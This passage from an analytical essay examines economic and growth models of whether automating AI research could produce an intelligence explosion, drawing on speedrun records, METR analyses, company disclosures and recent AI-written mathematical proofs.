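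The two results differ because of a choice about what counts as an experiment, and we can't tell from the data which choice is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, which leaves the number of employees as the only input that varies. Later estimates also cast doubt on the ratio. Epoch AI concluded that only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into final training runs.

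Whitfill and Wu report qualitatively similar results in all their checks, but a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. By their condition, a value below 1 means computing power would be a bottleneck in this specification too.

### A chain of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by not modelling how labour, chips and AI combine. They ask how strongly a gain in one generation of AI carries over to the next, and split the answer into three links. Better algorithms raise AI's capabilities, greater capabilities raise the effective amount of research, and more research improves the algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

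(return to research) × (response of research to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to efficiency) > 1

The model sets r, the return to research, to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points to the score, and the model assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With an r of 1, those 4.5 points must double the amount of research to sustain the next doubling of efficiency, which requires about 15% more research per point.

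Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that a later model made them four times as productive, and a factor of 4 over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research by 48%, about half the increase needed.

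The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, but averaging it over all 16 points may understate the latest gain per point. If the whole gain had come with the last 8 points, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold within six months, so the assumed growth in research inputs may already be out of date. METR calls the calibration very loose and the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link.

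Algorithmic progress may also accelerate without speeding up progress outside AI research. For example, if each 1% rise in A raises A's growth rate by 0.1% but weakens A's effect on other abilities by 0.2%, progress in those abilities slows while algorithmic progress accelerates. This could happen if automated research on algorithms needs little new data and most other work needs a lot.

AI may instead improve only some algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as in making finished models run faster, and smaller gains in basic model design. As in the earlier example of a growth spurt, the feedback weakens once the algorithms that AI improves least account for most of the compute.

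A model in an appendix to the paper has two genuine state variables, training efficiency and inference efficiency. Better training produces more capable AI researchers, and better inference lets more of them run on the same chips. Suppose that a 1% rise in training efficiency speeds up research on training by 0.7%, and a 1% rise in inference efficiency speeds up research on inference by 0.6%. Alone, neither reaches the 1% needed to keep growth from slowing; the shortfalls are 0.3 and 0.4. But if a 1% rise in each also speeds up research on the other by 0.4%, growth accelerates, because the product of these cross-effects (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) is larger than the product of the shortfalls (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12). If the cross-effects are only 0.3%, their product is 0.09 and growth slows.

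Under this condition, one kind of progress can partly make up for the other, while in Tadepalli's model the weaker one always determines the outcome. They differ because the condition treats the elasticities as fixed and describes what happens now, whereas Tadepalli tracks how they change as A rises. Both can be right, as in the earlier table, where growth rises roughly 30-fold before efficiency holds it back. Cunningham and colleagues think the inference loop is currently weak, because agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run.

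### Coding ability and research taste

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also separates two abilities, in this case coding ability and research taste. Coding ability determines how fast a company can run experiments. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, so it determines how much a company gains from each experiment. Radford and the students differ mainly in taste.

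The simulation has three stages. The first predicts an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, research speeds up mainly because AI's taste improves, until it matches that of the best human researcher and AI no longer needs people for research. From then on, coding matters less and less, because the company doesn't have enough chips to run all the experiments its AI could program. The fastest takeoffs usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of capabilities faster than the last. This requires taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of A raises the value of an experiment by a factor of 2^0.6, and β is 0.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, even with a fixed number of experiments.

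Better taste can therefore make up for a shortage of computing power, an effect that Tadepalli's model doesn't include. This works only if taste keeps improving far beyond the human range, which nobody has observed. If it doesn't, the intelligence explosion in some simulations stalls until the company gets more chips.

The model derives both abilities from effective compute, which is training compute times software efficiency, so they do not add a second state variable by themselves. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added one in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by simulating training runs explicitly, since a company benefits from a better algorithm only after it has trained a model with it. The simulation has to track both the best known algorithms and the ability of the latest finished model. Two companies with equally good algorithms can progress at different speeds if one has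 just finished a training run. Simulating training runs makes very fast takeoffs less likely, in line with Ord's argument about generation times.

The original version predicted when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised this method because one parameter, which describes whether the horizon's doublings get easier or harder over time, could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative doesn't separate taste from engineering, so it covers the time until AI automates research but not the takeoff afterwards.

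Lifland and colleagues accepted much of this objection and now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. Extrapolations of revenue and of time horizons gave similar dates, but all three methods depend on guesses about what level corresponds to an automated coder.

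Three months later the forecast changed sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with the most aggressive of their August parameters, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% in their model. They now expect AI to be able to replace all human researchers at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

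Keeping only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median date of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 makes the forecast slower, because most of the simulations that reach 1.7 by November rise more steeply than from 1.2 to 1.7 in half a year. Lifland and colleagues couldn't establish why the model had been wrong. A speed-up of 1.7 also doesn't show whether the acceleration sustains itself, because that depends on how much the next improvement in AI will add, and because the companies' computing power is still growing.

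## Several technologies that speed each other up

Most of the models so far hold computing hardware fixed, but AI can also help to design chips, better chips can run more AI researchers, and income from AI pays for more chips. Such loops already exist. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out, better chips power better tools for designing chips. But AI could do a far larger share of the work in each loop, and a loop that is too weak to matter by itself may matter once connected to others.

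*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives each technology its own knowledge stock. Each stock follows Jones's law with its own rate of fishing-out, and progress in one technology raises research output in the others.

### Two technologies that are too weak alone

Suppose software efficiency A and hardware quality B both start at 1 and, with time in years, follow

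dA/dt = 0.5 × A^0.8 × B^0.3 and dB/dt = 0.5 × B^0.8 × A^0.3

The exponent 0.8 is each technology's own return. A 1% rise in A raises the pace of software progress by 0.8%, so if hardware stayed constant, software's growth rate would fall by 13% each time A doubled. The exponent 0.3 is the cross-effect, which is how much each technology speeds up the other. When both technologies improve by 1%, the pace of each rises by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1%, which is more than 1%, so their growth rates rise.

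| Level of software | Growth per year, hardware fixed | Years needed | Growth per year, hardware improving too | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 32% | 6 | 63% | 4 |
| 100 | 20% | 15 | 79% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 30 | 100% | 10 |

With both improving, A and B become infinite after 20 years.

The 1.1 is the combined strength of the system, which mathematicians call the largest eigenvalue of the table of exponents. One mix of improvements raises the pace of every technology by the same multiple of its own improvement, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. Here the mix is 1% in each. If hardware helped software by 0.9 and software helped hardware by only 0.1, the mix would be 3% in software and 1% in hardware. The pace of software would then rise by 0.8 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.3% and that of hardware by 0.1 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1%, so the multiple would again be 1.1.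 Help in only one direction doesn't raise the combined strength. If software did nothing for hardware, the combined strength would be 0.8 however much hardware helped software, because hardware progress would fade and software progress would fade with it.

Loops can also run through several steps. The strength of such a loop is the product of the strengths of its steps, as in the chain of elasticities by Cunningham and colleagues, and the strengths of separate loops add. For example, a loop whose steps have strengths of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 has a strength of about 0.04, and raising the two strong steps to 1 would increase it only to 0.05.

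### Why one total isn't enough

The number of AI workers that a given set of chips can run depends on A × B. This product is 100 if software and hardware are both at 10, or if software is at 1 and hardware is at 100. In the equations above, it grows by 126% a year in the first case and by 219% in the second, where advanced hardware greatly speeds up progress in the less advanced software. A forecaster who knew only the product couldn't tell which growth rate to expect.

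A forecaster who watched only software could make a worse mistake. Suppose hardware progress starts ten times more slowly than before, at 5% a year, perhaps because new chip designs have to wait for new factories. The exponents are the same, so the combined strength is still 1.1. But software now improves faster than the hardware that helps it, so its growth falls from 50% to 29% a year over the first 17 years, while software becomes about 320 times as good. Growth then turns upwards, and both technologies become infinite after about 60 years instead of 20. A one-number model fitted to the first 17 years would miss this, because it would find a return of about 0.9 and predict a permanent slowdown.

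The combined strength therefore determines whether growth eventually accelerates, but the slowest technology in the loop has a large influence on when.

### From chips to the whole economy

An earlier version of the paper shows what the loops look like in an economy. In their slides, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, track three knowledge stocks, for software, for hardware quality and for the technology of the rest of the economy. They also track two stocks that money buys, ordinary machines and computer chips. AI labour is software efficiency times hardware quality times the number of chips. In each sector AI does a share f of the tasks that people used to do, and effective labour is

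(people)^(1 − f) × (AI labour)^f

To find the condition for explosive growth, we can ask how much growth in AI labour would be supported if AI labour grew by 1% a year. Research input for software would then grow by f% a year, and software efficiency by f × r%, where r is the returns to software research. Hardware quality would grow in the same way, with its own r. The growth in software efficiency and hardware quality together make up the technological channel.

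In the economic channel, AI labour raises output, and higher output pays for more chips. It does so directly, when AI produces goods and services, and indirectly, when AI research improves the technology of the rest of the economy. Adding up all the terms gives the condition

1 × f(software research) + 5 × f(hardware research) + 0.5 × f(other research) + 1 × f(production) > 1

The 5 is the return on chip research implied by the record of Moore's law. For software, the slides give an r of 0.83 for a chess program and about 1.3 for other programs, which the condition rounds to 1. The rest of the economy has an r of only 0.32, but reinvestment in machines raises its contribution to about 0.5. (This sum and the eigenvalue cross 1 at the same point but otherwise have different values.)

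| What AI does | Software research | Hardware research | Other research | Production | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.33 |
| The same, with an r of 0.83 for software | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| 13.3% of the tasks in every sector | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

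The third row differs most clearly from the standard model, in which progress fizzles out when r is 0.83. Here a little automation elsewhere, mostly in chip research, is enough to reverse that forecast. Holding hardware fixed shows only what software could do without this help.

An economy without AI is far below the threshold. The slides use a β of 3.4 for the economy's knowledge, based on measurements by Bloom and colleagues. In the terms of the two-technology example, knowledge falls short of a return of 1 by 3.4. Machines fall short by 0.6, because 1% more machines raise output by only 0.4%. The product of these shortfalls is 2.04. The cross-effects are 1, because better technology raises output and therefore investment in proportion, and 0.1, because more machines help research a little. Their product is 0.1, about a twentieth of what the threshold requires.

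In the 2026 paper's simulation, which is calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research along with 5% of tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years, meaning that the model's quantities become infinite. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add that automating about 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. By their newer estimates, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in goods production.

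Long-run growth rises steeply as automation approaches 13%. According to the column, 8% automation doubles the economy's long-run growth rate. The slides' coefficients imply that 8% automation multiplies it by 2.3, 10% by 3.6 and 12% by almost 9.

### Tasks that hold each other up

The 13% figure depends on a formula in which another 1% of AI labour always raises effective labour by f%, however much AI labour there already is. So if AI could do 13% of the tasks in an office, enough of it would make up for any shortage of people to do the other 87%. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas case, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1.

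Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that the elasticity is well below 1, and use 0.3. Tasks are then weak links, like the complementary tasks within AI research in Tadepalli's model, and the scarcest ones limit output. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at a set of tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of

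(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would add about 2% with σ = 0.5, and less with 0.3. If the tasks were half of all paid work, or a third of the economy, the gain would still be less than a fifth with σ = 0.3. It would be 50% with σ = 0.5 and more than threefold with σ = 0.75. Only at σ = 1, the value behind the 13% figure, does it become infinite.

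The same effect weakens the loops. Suppose σ is 0.5, and AI does 13% of the tasks with as much labour per task as people put into theirs. At that point, 1% more AI labour raises effective labour by 0.13%, just as in the Cobb-Douglas case. The middle column of the table shows how this response changes as AI labour grows while its share of tasks stays at 13%.

| AI labour (start = 1) | Gain from 1% more AI labour if AI still does 13% of tasks | Share of tasks AI must do to keep the gain at 0.13% |
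|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.015% | 32% |
| 100 | 0.0015% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.00015% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.000015% | 94% |

An economy exactly at the threshold would be far below it after one tenfold rise in AI labour.

Davidson and colleagues, who call this effect "endogenous dampening", agree that such bottlenecks are important, but reply that automating new tasks can offset the dampening if it advances fast enough. With σ = 0.5, the table's last column shows that the share of tasks left to people would have to fall from 87% to 68% during the first tenfold rise in AI labour, and eventually to about a third of its previous level with each further tenfold rise. Tadepalli's capability condition is a requirement of the same kind. The reply is mathematically sound, but it means a forecaster needs to know how quickly AI takes on the remaining tasks, because a one-time share of 13%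 is not enough. Their column acknowledges that the six-year simulation leaves these bottlenecks out.

The historical evidence gives some support to both sides. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have been lost. Better machines on a fixed set of tasks would have added little growth, as the dampening argument predicts, but automation kept spreading to new tasks. For the estimate, they had ChatGPT list typical tasks in each industry and judge year by year whether machines did them, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people at business tasks drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

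### An explosion in slow motion

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, using a model in which automation depends on the stock of ideas. Firms automate a task when machines become cheaper than workers, automation raises output, and part of that output pays for research that improves machines further. Their measure of combined strength, Φ, is 0.95 if machines keep improving at the pace seen across US business, and 2.06 if all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

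With Φ = 0.95, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Growth keeps rising towards 19% a year because the population also grows in the simulation. An economy below the threshold can accelerate for more than a century, so rising growth isn't evidence that it has crossed the threshold.

With Φ = 2.06, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. That is some forty years after the simulation starts in 2020. A simple formula for the time to infinity,

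1 / ((Φ − 1) × starting growth rate)

gives 23 years at the simulation's starting growth of 4.2%. Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to the weak links that firms have yet to automate. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, the explosion doesn't happen at all. Growth eventually slows to the rate at which people themselves get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Their examples of tasks likely to stay with people for decades include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

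Those examples also point to a limitation of their model, which has a single stock of ideas and applies the same automation process to goods and research, because research uses a share of all output. In the model, a shortage of kindergarten teachers therefore holds back the design of algorithms as much as the economy. Davidson and colleagues let AI take over software research completely while most other work stays with people, which seems closer to what AI companies are attempting. But their headline figures leave out weak links within research. Neither calibration combines separate technologies with tasks that block one another.

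Even without weak links, an economy just past the threshold may take decades to visibly accelerate. By the simple formula, an economy with a strength of 1.1 and starting growth of 3% a year would reach infinity in 333 years, and its growth rate would take half that time to double. AI starts out growing much faster. The column cites estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Together these trends multiply effective computing power roughly tenfold a year, and at that starting rate a strength of 1.1 leads to infinity in a little over four years. But much of the growth in chips comes from companies spending ever more of their income and of investors' money on them, and spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely.

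Proving that linked equations like these reach infinity takes care. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) reports that a proof he published in 2019 with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones contained an error that Trammell found. Trammell supplied a correct proof, and the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro later produced a simpler one.

### What the stocks don't record

Breadth in these models is the number of technologies that speed each other up, and it is fixed because research cannot add new ones. Each technology still follows the standard one-number model. Software efficiency measures how many AI workers the chips can run, but not what those workers can discover. Ord therefore calls the process a "labour explosion" and sees the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research that makes AI systems more intelligent.

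The error could also go the other way. In the apple-picking model, agents use up the ideas within their reach and leave the harder ones. Suppose AI does all software research but has already found nearly everything it can reach. Better chips would then run more AI workers, but they would find almost nothing, and the software term in the condition would drop from 1 towards 0. With 5% automation elsewhere, the sum would fall from 1.33 towards 0.33. This couldn't be detected from the stock of software efficiency, which would be the same if people had done the work and left plenty of easy ideas.

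The return of 5 for hardware has the same weakness. It describes chips between 1971 and 2014, and the stock of hardware quality contains no information about how many such improvements remain. If the future return were 1, as for software, the share of tasks that AI would have to take over in every sector would rise from 13% to 29%.

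## Data from AI research that could calibrate depth

Software efficiency alone doesn't show whether AI has already found the easy improvements, so a forecaster also has to know how deep the remaining ideas are. In this section, depth means how hard an idea is to find. Models like the apple-picking one need four measurements:

| Quantity | What it determines |
|---|---|
| AI's reach (h) | How much of the remaining progress AI can make |
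| Spread of the remaining gains over difficulty | How much the next rise in reach is worth |
| Rate at which new finds open up easy ones | Whether a given AI system contributes once or repeatedly |
| Gain in reach per idea found (b) | Whether progress sustains itself |

The examples so far used invented values for all four.

### Why a smooth trend can't supply them

Past growth in software efficiency is fairly easy to measure, but it doesn't determine any of these quantities. One reason is that difficulty has no natural unit. If a modeller stretches the scale so that ideas at 0.5 move to 0.7, the agents' reach also rises from 0.5 to 0.7, though their abilities haven't changed. The ideas below that point spread out to match, and the model fits past data exactly as well as before. Comparing reach across years or fields requires an independent measure of difficulty, such as the hours a skilled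 human would need.

The knowledge stock has the same problem. If a benchmark score rises by ten points a year, its percentage growth rate falls over time, while the exponential of the score grows at a constant rate. Cunningham and colleagues, who define capabilities as the exponential of a benchmark index, note that this choice affects the size of a single link in their feedback loop but not the product of all the links.

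Rising reach can also look like a permanent speed-up, as in the apple-picking example with a better model every year. Yearly progress there, on a logarithmic scale, is roughly

human search + ln(old unreachable share / new unreachable share)

and a forecaster who looks at the trend sees only the sum. A steady pace of 1.0 a year fits each of these cases:

| What produces the trend | Pace if new AI models stop coming |
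|---|---|
| People contribute 0.5, and each year's AI cuts the unreachable share by 40% | 0.5 |
| People contribute 0.2, and each year's AI cuts the unreachable share by 55% | 0.2 |
| AI doubles the output of people who would manage 0.5 alone | 1.0 |

To tell these cases apart, researchers need records of individual discoveries: who made them, how hard they were, and what was left afterwards.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

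The best public record of this kind is the nanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed quality on eight Nvidia H100 chips as fast as possible. Each record is a new version of the training code, which anyone can read. The time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, over 77 records. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a record of 81.2 seconds from May 2026, and Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that an AI system then cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, which is about 35 times as fast as at the start.

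METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by depth with the help of an AI coding tool. Its four levels run from shallow, such as upgrading a software library or lowering a single constant from 30 to 15, to breakthrough, a new idea that others adopt widely. The one clear breakthrough is Muon, an optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training). It cut training time by 21%, and developers have since used it for much larger models. Paired Head Attention, a new way for the model to relate words to one another, is an example of a deep idea.

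Deeper ideas did not always give larger speed-ups. Switching to a newly released library made training 30% faster, a bigger gain than Muon gave. Shallow and moderate records together made training about 21 times as fast, and the deep records and the breakthrough added another factor of about 1.5. But many of the shallow gains came from applying ideas that others had worked out elsewhere, so a forecaster who weighs discoveries by their speed-ups could overrate shallow ideas. METR estimates that ideas imported from papers and libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0 and newly invented ones for 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records rests on a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

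In a later analysis, METR estimated how much human labour the records took. It interviewed two contributors, who spent about 142 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% speed-up. It also had an AI model judge the effort behind every record. Before about the 19th record, a 1% speed-up cost around $200 of labour, and since then it has cost around $2,500, or 16 hours. A newly invented improvement costs about eight times as much per 1% as an imported one. Hours per 1% could serve as the measure of depth that the apple-picking model needs.

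The estimates are rough, however. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours and the AI judge estimated about 7. Failed attempts take up most of the time but mostly leave no trace in the code. The three students behind the 81.2-second record had dozens of ideas fail before they found one that saved 0.6 seconds. Also, imported ideas take little effort only because someone else already did the work of developing them.

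The cost of each 1% improvement has stayed roughly constant since early 2025, while training became about twice as fast. Taken literally, this implies a β of about 0, or no fishing-out. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Contributors also had better AI tools over time, which might have hidden a rise in difficulty.

Results on such a small model also do not always carry over to large ones, because many new algorithms help more in larger training runs, as *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* stresses. A small-scale test would then miss part of the value of some deep ideas and overrate tricks that only help small models.

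### Agents against people

By March 2026, the official history credited four records to AI systems working with people. *Aster* (2026) lists the gains of three of them as 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. The fourth came from Station, which raised a minimum learning rate and found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months. METR rated all four records as shallow or moderate, but said they looked much like a random sample of recent human records. If a fifth of human records were deep, four in a row would be shallow or moderate 41% of the time, so four records are too few to show that agents are less able than people to find deep improvements.

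Experiments in which people and AI agents both put increasing effort into the same problem are more informative. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024, records human and agent scores as their time and spending increase. Agents score higher than people on small budgets but lower on large ones, and Cunningham and Shetty say these curves roughly match the shape their model predicts. The point where the curves cross has since moved. Cunningham and colleagues report that newer models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but still fail most complex debugging problems.

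Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, from March 2026, shows the same pattern within a single run. Over two days, an agent tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model and kept about 20 (3%). Together these cut the time needed to reach the quality of GPT-2 by 11%, an average of a little over half a percent each. Karpathy had missed these changes when tuning the same code by hand, but he did not consider them novel research.

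METR then ran six AI models on the speedrun, starting from the 78th record, with up to $10,000 each for computing power and AI usage. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. People would have spent about $3,750 and $2,500 to get the same gains. The agents were therefore more expensive than people by the end, and METR puts their expenditure horizons at $3,300 and $2,300. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only 50–60% of their speed-up, because some changes worked only for this exact target.

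The comparison may be a little unfair to the agents. Experiments made up 70–90% of their costs, partly because METR's set-up gave them constant access to 32 chips, but METR left computing power out of the human costs. Agents had also contributed to the 78th record, which lowers the gains for further agents if the apple-picking model is right.

### The spring 2026 picture is out of date

AI agents are no longer limited to finding shallow improvements and soon running out of them, as many people thought in April 2026. METR tested only older models, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out, and newer ones do much better.

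Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes 153 runs with 18 AI models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Every run started from the same code, which needed 3,290 steps, and had no internet access. The best human entry needed 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

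None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models had similar ideas but differed in how they tested them. Training the same recipe twice gives slightly different results, so a small gain is hard to distinguish from luck. Weaker models rejected an idea after one bad run, or concluded that it didn't work when the fault was in their own code. The strongest models repeated borderline tests and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also began to test pairs of changes that hurt individually but helped together.

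The apple-picking model leaves out this skill, because an agent in it either can or can't find an idea. In these runs, two agents with nearly the same list of ideas got very different results. They would have scored about the same on a measure of reach that only counts which ideas an agent can think of.

Agents have also made progress on problems that other agents had already worked on. On the autoresearch task, where a lower score means a model predicts text better, Recursive's system improved the community's best score from 0.9372 to 0.9109. That is equivalent to reaching the same quality 1.3 times as fast. In the apple-picking model, an old agent would have gained little on this task, so a gain of this size is what we would expect if reach had risen.

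### What AI companies disclose

Speedruns are small and public, but most of the relevant research happens inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates by the length and type of task. In October 2026, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that these agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

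Success by task length measures reach almost directly, in human hours. But researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and if they give them harder ones as the agents improve, the doubling from 23% to 46% understates the change. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this. A single number h also can't describe the gap between 79% and 25% unless the two kinds of task differ greatly in length. Cunningham and colleagues expected large gains on code for running finished models. The low success rate there doesn't refute them, since writing such code and speeding it up are different tasks, but it shows that researchers have to measure reach for each kind of work.

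Anthropic sorts its research work into 378 task categories. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites the company's estimate that AI did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 under only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. This figure is closer to Tadepalli's share of automated tasks than to reach, because it measures how much work AI does but not how hard that work is. If Anthropic published how long tasks in each category typically take a human and when AI took the category over, outsiders could plot how AI progresses to harder work.

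### The pretraining-loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, after the initial training run. METR calculated from these data that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Under standard scaling laws, which relate the loss to computing power and data, it should have fallen more slowly.

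How much research progress changes depends on how loss converts to efficiency. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by 10% with each doubling of effective compute. If that part starts at 1, the first doubling removes 0.1, but after ten doublings the next one removes only 0.035. At that point, the loss would fall seven times faster than at the start only if doublings came about 20 times as often. A more likely explanation for a sevenfold speedup is that something else changed too, such as the training data or the scaling law itself. Better data about code could lower the loss on code more than it improves the model elsewhere. And if the test text includes recent code that AI wrote, later models may predict it more easily.

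METR's finding shows that progress at OpenAI, by this measure, has accelerated. It also weakens Cunningham and Shetty's view that easy ideas are scarce in pre-training. If AI research caused most of the acceleration, that view was wrong.

But a series of rises in reach and a permanent multiplier on human research can produce the same loss curve, so we can't tell from the curve alone what caused the faster pace or whether it will last. OpenAI could distinguish the two by comparing the curve with the dates its researchers got new models. If each model soon exhausts the ideas within its reach, gains should be largest in the first weeks after a release and then fade. If AI multiplies everyone's output, the pace should stay high until the next release and then rise again.

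### How fast reach can rise

Mathematics offers a better view of reach, because the difficulty of its famous problems is known independently of AI. In the spring of 2026, Tao said that AI had helped to solve fifty-odd of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that about six hundred were left, and that AI was solving the easiest ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts on his blog that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that computing the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, by constructing spaces that are continuously but not smoothly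 equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere.

In about eight months, AI went from solving the easiest open problems to solving some of the hardest. Forecasts that assume a slow, even rise in h have to allow for a jump of this size. In the recursive model, progress speeds up sharply once agents pass human reach. It is impossible to say whether these proofs are beyond human reach, because people had failed to find them for decades but might have found them eventually.

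How much of this carries over to AI research depends on the kind of work. A computer can check a proof in full, and one successful attempt is enough. In AI research, a change may look good on a small model and fail on a large one, and a full-scale test can cost millions of dollars. Progress also comes from combining many small gains that are hard to distinguish from noise, and Prime Intellect found the largest differences between models in this kind of work. OpenAI's figures also suggest a gap between mathematics and AI research. Its agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, weeks before one of the company's internal models settled a famous conjecture.

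Some parts of AI research do resemble mathematics. Muon came from work on a method for making matrices orthogonal, and a faster version of a heavily used piece of code is easy to verify. The rise in reach should carry over most strongly to these parts. The share of solvable problems is harder to infer because companies announce the problems AI solved but rarely list its failed attempts. A list of all attempts, with the effort spent on each, would make it possible to estimate h.

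### The starting-point test

One experiment could distinguish the models more directly than any trend. Researchers would take two versions of an algorithm that perform equally well, one improved only by people and one improved by agents. They would give a new agent the same budget to improve each version and compare the gains. As a control, they would have people continue improving both versions. The comparison doesn't require a unit for A because the two versions start with equal performance.

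In a one-number model, all further gains are the same from both starting points because A is the same. In the apple-picking example, both versions have 0.625 of the ideas left, but agents can reach 0.3125 after human work and only 0.125 after agent work. Spending 0.2 on a new agent finds 63% of the ideas agents can reach, which cuts the remaining ideas by 32% after human work and 13% after agent work. People would do equally well from both starting points because they can find every kind of idea.

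If people in the two-field example have reached levels (8, 8), while agents that can only work in one field have reached (15, 1), a new agent gains about half as much from the agents' version as from the people's, because its field is at 15 instead of 8. But people gain eight times as much from the agents' version as from their own, because they can move into the neglected field.

| Model | Agents' gain after agent work, relative to after human work | People's gain after agent work, relative to after human work |
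|---|---|---|
| One number | 1 | 1 |
| Apple-picking | 0.4 | 1 |
| Apple-picking, where each two hard finds open one easy one | 0.35 | 1 |
| Two fields, agents confined to one | 0.53 | 8 |

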